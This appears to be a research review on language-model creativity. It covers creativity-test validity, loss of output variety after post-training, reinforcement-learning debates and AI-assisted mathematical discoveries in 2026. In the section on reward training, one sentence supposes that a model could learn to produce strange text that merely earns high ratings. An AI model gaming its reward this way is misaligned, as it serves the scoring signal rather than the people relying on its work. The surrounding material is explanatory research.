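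### How specific a test can be

A creativity test can't be a perfect measure of an outcome and also be independent of general capability if the outcome depends heavily on capability. Schapiro and colleagues express this as a ceiling. If v is the test's validity and R is the correlation between the outcome and general capability, then

specificity ≤ v × √(1 − R²) + R × √(1 − v²)

(The formula assumes that v and R are positive.) It follows from the fact that three correlations have to be consistent with one another. If a test correlates strongly with Chatbot Arena, and Chatbot Arena correlates strongly with MMLU-Pro, the test's own correlation with MMLU-Pro can only fall within a certain range. Let a be that correlation. The specificity is then

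specificity = (v − a × R) / √(1 − R²)

and the ceiling is what this gives when a has its lowest possible value.

For Chatbot Arena, R is 0.87, so a test with perfect validity would have a specificity of only √(1 − R²), or about 0.49. Such a test would rank models exactly as the users do, and a large part of that ranking depends on general capability.

The ceiling rises quickly as validity falls. It is 0.96 for the association chains, which have a validity of 0.71, and 1 for the DAT, which has a validity of 0.49. A test with a validity of 0.49 could in principle measure nothing but the part of the ranking unrelated to MMLU-Pro. None of the tests in the table comes close to its ceiling, so the ceiling doesn't explain why their specificity is low.

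The second formula explains the results better. The published figures imply that the Remote Associates Test correlates with MMLU-Pro at about 0.63, which gives a specificity of (0.62 − 0.63 × 0.87) / 0.49, or roughly 0.15. The DAT's implied correlation with MMLU-Pro is only about 0.34, so its specificity is higher even though its validity is lower.

### Does the adjustment remove half of creativity?

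Creative work has to be appropriate as well as new, and more capable models usually give more appropriate answers. Controlling for general capability may therefore remove much of the variation in appropriateness from creativity scores.

Suppose a creativity score is the sum of two parts with equal variance: novelty, which is unrelated to general capability, and appropriateness, which depends entirely on it. The score then correlates with capability at 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is close to the figures for the Intelligence Index in *AGC-Bench*. Controlling for capability leaves only novelty, so a program that prints random words would score very well.

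Tests suggest that general capability is more closely related to how well a model fulfills a task than to the novelty or variety of its ideas. In the conditional version of the DAT, where every noun has to relate to a cue, Schapiro and colleagues found that appropriateness had a correlation of 0.50 with the Chatbot Arena writing ranking, while novelty had a correlation of −0.12. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports that larger models were better at fulfilling the task but did not produce a wider range of ideas.

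Some researchers doubt that creativity can be cleanly separated from capability. In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) define creativity as novelty multiplied by quality, and argue that removing every effect of general capability would also remove part of the quality. They propose measuring how well a model does on unusual questions, which they identify by the share of four-word sequences in each question and its answers that never appear in the Pile, a large public collection of text.

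One study sorted the questions in existing benchmarks from most ordinary to most unusual, divided them into five groups and ranked models separately on each group. It then compared these rankings with Chatbot Arena's creative-writing ranking, using a statistic that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On a set of creative-writing prompts, agreement was between 0.06 and 0.15 for the three most ordinary groups, but 0.39 and 0.33 for the two most unusual. The pattern was similar for GPQA Diamond, a science exam not designed to test creativity.

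Unusual questions aren't just harder ones. In a set of competition mathematics problems, the most novel questions overlapped with the most difficult ones less than a random selection did. But the creative-writing ranking correlates at 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's overall ranking, so unusual questions might just be better at revealing general capability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't rule this out. It would help to compare each group of questions with the overall ranking too. If agreement with that ranking rose just as much, the result would be little evidence about creativity in particular.

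Wang and colleagues also tested methods meant to make models more creative, using four small models. Doubling the temperature raised novelty by 37% but cut quality by 56%. Asking the model to adopt a persona raised novelty by 8% and cut quality by 13%. A sampling method called min-p, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one, raised quality by 12% but cut novelty by 16%. Novelty is therefore easy to change separately, but these results aren't enough to show that creativity is too. The trade-off may be less severe in larger models, which can follow complicated instructions better.

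Creative answers must be appropriate as well as new, and one way to account for this is to compare novelty only among answers that work. The mathematics task in *CreativityPrism* counts a solution as new only if it is also correct. Weaker models solve fewer of the hard problems, so a fair comparison would use problems that both strong and weak models can solve. If the strong models' correct solutions were no more unusual than the weak models', novelty would be separable from capability even among answers that work.

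Forecasters can test whether a creativity score is useful without first removing the effect of general capability from creative work. They could predict an outcome, such as how often a model finds a new solution that works, first from a general capability index alone and then from the index and the creativity score together. If the second prediction is more accurate for models that weren't used to fit it, the score is useful for forecasting, even if it measures something other than creativity.

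## Why more capable models can give less varied answers

A model can improve on almost every benchmark while its answers to the same request become more alike. The main cause seems to be post-training, which makes a model more reliable partly by concentrating its probabilities on a few typical answers. Different prompts can recover much of the lost variety, so repetitive answers don't always mean a model can produce only a few.

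### How researchers measure variety

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as one for a social media motto. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model, turned the answers into embeddings and calculated the average cosine similarity between them. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

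Two answers to the same request can have a cosine of 0.8 even when their ideas differ, because their topics, lengths and styles are similar. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed some of the same data and found a median cosine of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so models do repeat themselves, but less than the raw figures suggest. The river metaphor is also an extreme example, because individual models varied less on time than on any of the other 11 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

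*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts different answers more directly. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), it sorts a model's answers into groups of equivalents and counts the groups. It also scores usefulness by modelling a user who reads the answers one at a time and may stop after any of them. Good answers raise the score unless they repeat earlier ones. The 20 models in the study gave significantly less varied answers than human writers. Jiang and colleagues had no human comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small attempt at one because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

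Semantic entropy also groups answers by meaning, but it takes account of how likely each group is:

semantic entropy = −(the sum of P × ln P over all groups)

Suppose someone asks a model how to retrieve a key from behind a radiator. If its answers use a wire with probability 0.6, a magnet with probability 0.3 and a taped ruler with probability 0.1, the entropy is 0.90. The answers are then about as varied as if they were spread evenly over e^0.90 ≈ 2.5 ideas. If every answer used a wire, the entropy would be 0.

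### Variety does not rise with capability

Schapiro and colleagues compared the *Artificial Hivemind* and *NoveltyBench* results with MMLU-Pro scores. The correlation for *Artificial Hivemind* was −0.59 across 21 models, but with so few models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.81 to −0.21. For *NoveltyBench* it was −0.32 across 24 models, with a plausible range of −0.64 to 0.10, so only the *Artificial Hivemind* correlation is clearly negative. Neither set of models includes GPT-5 or any Claude 4 model.

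*NoveltyBench* reports that larger models often give less varied answers than smaller ones in the same family. Google's Gemma 2 models fit this pattern. Their usefulness scores, which count both variety and quality, fall from 4.63 at 2 billion parameters to 3.93 at 9 billion and 3.77 at 27 billion. Meta's Llama 3 models fit it less well, with scores that rise from 2.81 at 1 billion to 3.76 at 8 billion, then fall to 3.39 at 405 billion. Lower-quality answers may reduce the smallest models' scores.

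Semantic entropy barely changes with model size. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* measured it on problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects. The model wrote each solution step by step, and at every step the researchers sampled ten continuations and grouped them by meaning. Entropy was 2.13 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 2.08 for the 405-billion-parameter version, while the score for fulfilling the task nearly doubled, from 0.27 to 0.51.

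However, the entropy of ten samples can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 (assuming natural logarithms), so both models were close to the maximum. Their scores are equivalent to about 8.4 and 8.0 equally likely ideas out of ten, and a larger sample might have shown a bigger difference in either direction. In a story-writing task, GPT-4o scored 2.17 and the small Llama model scored 1.89. The results show that variety doesn't reliably increase with capability, but they don't show that it always falls.

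Tests of single-response originality don't predict variety either. Schapiro and colleagues found no test that significantly predicted either measure of variety, and the Divergent Association Task (DAT) correlated with them at 0.30 and 0.06. With a sample of about 25 models, they could easily have missed a modest relationship, but a direct comparison of models before and after instruction tuning gives stronger evidence that originality and variety can diverge. The table shows each model's average DAT score and the number of different words it used across 40 ten-word lists.

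| Model | DAT score before tuning | DAT score after | Different words before | Different words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 84.0 | 341 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 87.6 | 331 | 236 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 76.1 | 298 | 120 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2 | 81.2 | 351 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 | 77.9 | 159 | 99 |
| Average | 77.4 | 81.4 | 296 | 97 |

All five models used fewer different words after tuning. Llama 3.2 3B put "basket" in every list. The rise in the average DAT score is less certain, since one model's score fell and Gemma 2 accounts for more than half of the total gain.

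Models can score well on the DAT without being repetitive. Command R+, an instruction-tuned model from Cohere, ranked 14th of 55 and used 351 different words, while GPT-5.4, which ranked first, used 98. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 added only one word to GPT-5.4's total.

### Models from different companies

Jiang and colleagues found that when each model repeats itself, asking several models adds less variety than one might expect, because different models also give similar answers. The average cosine similarity between two models' answers to the same request was between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

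The models were still far from interchangeable. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to each request from 25 models and picked out the 50 most alike. These came from about eight models on average, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers picked at random would come from about 22.

Answers from different companies' models also seem to be growing more similar over time. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped the models into nine periods and measured the cosine distance between answers from different companies' models in the same period. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To keep companies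 with many models from dominating, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period, and found a downward trend every time.

Patel and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that models are becoming less creative at open-ended tasks. They collected one answer per request from each model, so they couldn't measure whether any model's own range of answers had narrowed. They also treated each list of uses as a single text and did not control for its length. If newer models write longer lists in a more standard format, the texts could become more alike even if the ideas didn't. The much smaller decline on ordinary requests is consistent with this. Some of the convergence may also come from companies training their models on similar data or on one another's outputs, which has little to do with capability.

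### How rewards narrow the answers

When developers use reinforcement learning to raise the ratings of a model's answers, they usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Otherwise the model might learn to produce strange text that happens to get high ratings. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. The best balance between reward and penalty gives each answer a probability in proportion to

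original probability × e^(reward / β)

A small difference in reward can greatly change how likely each answer is. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher. If β is 0.05, the higher-reward answer becomes about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as the other, which gives it a probability of 88%.

Answers of equal quality can also drift apart if raters have a slight preference for what is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They describe the reward as

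reward = quality + α × ln(original probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the first formula gives probabilities proportional to

original probability^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality / β)

If several answers are equally good, the second part is the same for all of them, so training raises the original probabilities to a power greater than one and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so that the power is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Training has raised the first joke's probability from 0.5 to 0.78, even though it is no better than the other two.

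Cubing the probabilities has the same effect as lowering the temperature to one-third. In this example, a temperature of 3 would restore the original probabilities but would also weaken the advantage training gave good answers over bad ones. In practice, temperature acts on one token at a time, so a high setting can ruin an answer halfway through.

To test for typicality bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same rating for correctness. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a pretrained model gave it a higher probability, and the estimates of α were 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. This supports the theory, but the more typical of two equally correct answers may also be clearer, in which case the raters were right to prefer it. The estimates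 also used an average probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so they don't measure the power in real training.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models were asked to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls gave the same one. For some requests, the model favoured one option by odds of over a million to one. A temperature of 2 would still leave those odds at about 1,100 to one.

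### Where variety disappears

Reinforcement learning is only one stage of post-training, and in some models it causes little of the loss of variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published versions from every stage. All the versions started from the same base model, which had been pretrained but not post-trained. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each request in 15 tasks and measured the distances between the answers' embeddings.

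The Think version learned from worked solutions by two other models, and the Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources. Both then went through preference training and reinforcement learning, in that order. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better answer in each pair. RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

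| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety by imitating two teachers, before any training with rewards. Typicality bias therefore can't have caused that loss directly, although the teachers may have picked up the bias in their own training. Further training on the broader Instruct data recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, but preference training then removed much of that gain. Formatting may also reduce variety. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that the markers that divide a chat into turns make answers more alike, even at high temperatures.

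Some of the lost variety was worthless because it consisted of different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compared the variety of all answers with the variety of correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, about 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers, so most of it was a real narrowing. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another. We would therefore expect some negative correlation between variety and general capability simply because more capable models make fewer errors.

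The trade-off is also clear in stories, which can't be sorted into correct and incorrect. By one estimate, 16 stories from the base model were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones. After full post-training, the figure was about 2.6, but a model judge preferred the post-trained model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero's stories were as varied as the base model's but no better.

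### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning can use an automatic check instead of human raters, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers disagree about whether this training enables models to find new solutions or only makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

The usual evidence is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

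pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Training has raised the average success rate on a single try from 10% to 45%. But with seven or more tries at each problem, the base model solves more problems on average. With 64 tries, it almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

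*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in several model families. They conclude that the base model could already produce all the reasoning that the trained model used, and that training left the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. The Olmo results agree in part. On school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and the Think version 93%, but with 16 tries every version solved between 94% and 97% of them.

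Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability, because a lucky guess counts as a solution. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 possible answers has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries. Researchers need to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

It is also unclear what it means for a solution to be "already present". A language model gives almost any text some probability, so in a trivial sense the base model can already produce almost any solution. But if training raises the probability of a proof from one in a billion to one in ten, users would reasonably call that proof new. The formula for reinforcement learning allows such an increase when β is small, but in practice the model has to produce the proof at least once during training to be rewarded for it.

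*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, in reply to Yue and colleagues, that a curriculum, which sets problems in a helpful order, can let a model solve problems that its base model could not solve in the same large number of tries. The paper accepts that standard training often leaves the base model's limits unchanged, and attributes this to the problems on which every attempt fails. These problems most require new reasoning, but they give the model nothing to learn from. A curriculum can make success on harder problems likely enough for training to reinforce it.

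By 2026 the dispute had therefore narrowed. Both papers hold that the standard method mostly makes known solutions more reliable, but they differ on whether reinforcement learning can do more. Outsiders can't settle the question for the strongest models, because the comparison requires their base models, which the leading companies generally keep private.

### Getting more varied answers

Changing how a program samples tokens has had limited success in making answers more varied. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which discards relatively unlikely tokens, with a temperature of 2, but 61% of pairs of answers still had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They took this as a reason to work on training as well. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one method's failure is weak evidence about others, especially since the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in variety.

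Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of the request for a metaphor, across 12 topics and 15 models. One asked the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something different. Another asked it to write as a poet known for startling imagery. All five wordings increased the spread of the answers' embeddings, and these two reduced the share of answers that used the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers that were hard to classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance, so much of the extra variety may have been in how the answers were phrased.

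Asking for several answers at once seems to work better. *Verbalized Sampling* tests a method in which the user asks for, say, five jokes along with the probability of each. The most typical response to "tell me a joke" is a single well-known joke, but the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes is a varied set. In creative writing, the method raised variety to 1.6 to 2.1 times its usual level for the same total number of answers, recovered about 67% of the base model's variety, and improved human ratings by 26%. Asking for too many answers at once lowered their quality.

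GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more from the method than their smaller versions did, though two pairs of models are not much evidence for a general rule. If the pattern holds, more capable models may give repetitive answers to a plain request even though they can produce a wide range.

Developers can also reward variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that selects good but rare answers as training examples and another that rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness. Further training can either increase or reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models vary too much compared with the text they are meant to imitate and others too little, and that training on examples can move both closer to the right amount.

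### Changing variety without changing capability

The best evidence that output variety can change independently of general capability comes from prompting. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that verbalized sampling, a prompting method that leaves the model itself unchanged, made answers more varied without making them less accurate or less safe.

Training can also change variety with little effect on capability. Llama 3.1 70B and the later Llama 3.3 70B are the same size and score 63% and 66% on MMLU-Pro. But the later model's variety is more than a quarter lower on the measure based on *Artificial Hivemind*, and its *NoveltyBench* usefulness score is 2.87, compared with 3.72 for the earlier model. This is only one pair, and developers may not be able to restore variety without losing capability. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its base model's variety but solved only 50% to 61% of the school mathematics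 problems, compared with 93% for the Think version.

The case is weaker for creativity as a whole. A wider range of answers may contain no better ideas than a narrow one, as the reworded requests for metaphors suggest. The successful prompts also seem to restore variety the model had before post-training, and they don't show that prompting can make a model more inventive than its pretraining allows. Still, their success shows that a test using one plain request can underestimate the range of ideas a model could produce with a different prompt.

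## New results in mathematics and science from generating and checking many candidates

Varied answers are most useful when there is a way to identify the good ones. If a computer can test every candidate, a system can find a new result even when almost everything it tries fails. In 2026, AI systems settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in some cases after very large searches. How these results bear on whether creativity is separable from general capability depends on how much they owe to the models' general capability, to the number of attempts, and to people who guided the models toward the right approach.

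### Propose, test, keep the best

In a generate-and-check system, a language model proposes candidates and a program called a checker scores them. The checker can be, for example, a simulator, a set of software tests, or a proof assistant, which verifies every step of a mathematical proof. The system keeps the best candidates and gives them to the model as starting points for the next round.

Google DeepMind built an early example called FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). One problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid with three positions in each direction, without any three of the points lying on a line. The language model wrote short programs to choose the points, and the checker ran each program, rejected any set that broke this rule and counted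 the points in the rest. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, when the best that mathematicians had found was 496.

AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, works on whole programs. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them, with their scores, in a prompt for one of Google's Gemini models, which generates changes to the code. It runs and scores the new program, then adds it to the database. The database favours programs that differ from one another as well as those that score highly, so one early success doesn't crowd out everything else. Among other things, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method, from 1969.

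Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | One function of 10 to 20 lines | A file of hundreds of lines |
| Model outputs needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from a stronger language model | None | Better results |

The last row is direct evidence about separability. In FunSearch, most of the improvement came from repeated variation and selection, and using a more capable model did not improve the results. AlphaEvolve's results depended on both this process and the model's capability. They got worse when Novikov and colleagues made the model start from the same program every time, and also when only a small model proposed the changes.

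Mathematicians later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. But no single expert knows all the areas involved, so the system's advantage was breadth more than depth. For unknown reasons, it also did better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this".

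### Variation and selection in people

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that human creativity works in much the same way. People produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, then keep the ones that do. Campbell called this blind variation and selective retention.

Dean Keith Simonton developed the theory and connected it with evidence about careers. Under what he calls the equal-odds rule, the share of a person's works that succeed stays roughly constant, so scientists and composers produce the most successes in the same periods that they produce the most failures. If the rule held exactly, the way to make more discoveries would be to make more attempts.

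Simonton later proposed a formula for how creative an idea is:

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

In this formula, p is the probability that the idea comes to mind straight away, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how well the person already knew it would be useful. All three run from 0 to 1. A routine method might have p = 0.9, u = 1 and v = 0.9, for a score of 0.01. An unlikely idea that unexpectedly works might have p = 0.1, u = 1 and v = 0.2, for a score of 0.72. An unlikely idea that fails scores 0, as the standard definition of creativity requires.

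Critics object that creative people are rarely blind. Robert Weisberg argues that they mostly build on expertise, one step at a time. Simonton replies that blindness comes in degrees. Language models aren't blind either, because their training makes some proposals much more likely than others. A more capable model should be better at guessing which ideas will work and so need fewer attempts. By Simonton's formula, this foresight makes each idea less creative, even though it makes discoveries more frequent. People who define creativity by the process could therefore disagree with those who define it by the results about whether it rises with capability.

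### What more attempts can achieve

The formula for pass@k also applies to a search. If each of 10,000 independent attempts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
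| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

Making the model a hundred times more likely to succeed on each attempt has almost the same effect as giving it a hundred times as many attempts. A discovery alone therefore can't show whether a more inventive model or a bigger search produced it.

However, attempts by the same model are not independent. If 10,000 attempts are all variations on 100 ideas, and variations on the same idea succeed or fail together, they count as only 100 attempts, and the chance of success falls from 63% to 1%. The low output variety of many post-trained models can therefore make a search less likely to succeed.

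Shared blind spots cause a similar problem. Suppose a model has a 2 in 10,000 chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a set, and no chance of solving those in the other half. Its average chance is still 1 in 10,000, but with 10,000 attempts at each problem it would solve only 43% of them, and with unlimited attempts no more than 50%. Adding other companies' models helps less if they have the same blind spots. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models to find faults in a promising argument, but not treating their agreement as confirmation, because their errors aren't independent.

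Checking each step can help far more than adding attempts. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a model has a one in ten chance of getting each step right. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is one in ten billion. If a checker can confirm each step before the model moves on, the model needs about ten attempts per step, or 100 in total. An agent that checks its proofs this way solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). The calculation assumes that someone already knows which ten steps to aim for. Finding them may be the most creative part of the work, and a checker can confirm only that an intermediate result is true, not that it will help complete the proof.

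### Two counterexamples

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that it can grow faster than he conjectured. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

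Two months later, on 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials, which are sums of terms such as 3x²y. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first one. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem, and that several independent mathematicians have verified the result.

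Checking such a counterexample takes little more than calculating a determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place. Finding one is much harder. Three polynomials in three variables, each of degree up to five, have 168 coefficients in total. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^80 maps to try. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. A checker alone was therefore not enough, and the model or the person guiding it must have narrowed the search enormously.

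### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. One version of the problem allows an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller, to act on the fluid. The force has to be smooth because, as Quanta Magazine explains, mathematicians could otherwise produce strange behaviour in the fluid just by choosing a strange force.

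On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth force can make the equations blow up. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about a century of work for one agent. The proof has a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen later showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to OpenAI's written one. The Lean check establishes the theorem, but readers of the written version may be studying a different argument.

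Credit for the result is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Alpöge for almost a year. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, extensively and had a breakthrough on 15 August, according to a summary by the software developer Simon Willison. After hearing that rumours of their work had reached OpenAI, they contacted the company and learned that it had a team working on a related problem with a similar approach. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that what Buckmaster typed into Codex in the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

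The similarity between the approaches doesn't settle who is right, because the main strategy was already public and another team could have started from the same publications. Tao (2026) explains that Alpöge and Buckmaster extended a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. The method builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections, which the slower parts of the flow then amplify.

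The dispute matters for separability because a good strategy greatly increases the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If OpenAI's agents chose their strategy unaided, the result is strong evidence that AI systems can be inventive. If they started with a human strategy that was already close to working, the result is stronger evidence that they can carry out a long, difficult plan.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Matei Coiculescu joined them in proving the same for the related Euler equations. The proofs relied heavily on AI, and both have Lean versions. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says the Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the routes mathematicians had expected to work. That route is to build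 an approximate solution by computer, then prove that an exact one exists nearby.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the points where a certain function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. If it is true, mathematicians can estimate very accurately how many prime numbers are below any given number.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude had failed in its first reported attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. The result was checked by mathematicians and with Lean, a proof assistant. According to *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026),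 the search used about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on separate parts of a task, and all 650 ideas from the first round failed.

On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version from which most of the same consequences follow. It was one of 377 results that the company announced that day, by the count in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). (Williams gives the number as 706.)

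Alpöge then released a full proof on 20 November, made with Claude. The only detailed account of how they found it is Alpöge's own, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its timeline begins with one of OpenAI's announcements on 6 October and ends 41 days later. Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and finding the right place to apply them. After that, Alpöge writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

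Alpöge gives one example. Stepanov's older method proves a version of the hypothesis for functions instead of whole numbers. It relies on multiplicity, the number of times an expression equals zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The work in the simplified setting suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge, who works for Anthropic and isn't a neutral witness, credits Claude with ideas as well as calculation.

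The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean code, with no written paper. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers checked it in about a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement and not an easier one with the same name. Several separate checkers, including two formally proved never to accept a false proof, then accepted every step.

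Alessandro Maria Masullo had meanwhile been working on a proof without AI. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Masullo's unfinished 940-page draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

### Computer science and biology

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Since 1995, computer scientists have had a method for finding one whose running time grows in proportion to the number of links, but it depends on random choices. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an equally fast method that uses no randomness. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely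 generated by AI". The model was GPT-6.2 Astra, which anyone can pay to use. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified what it produced.

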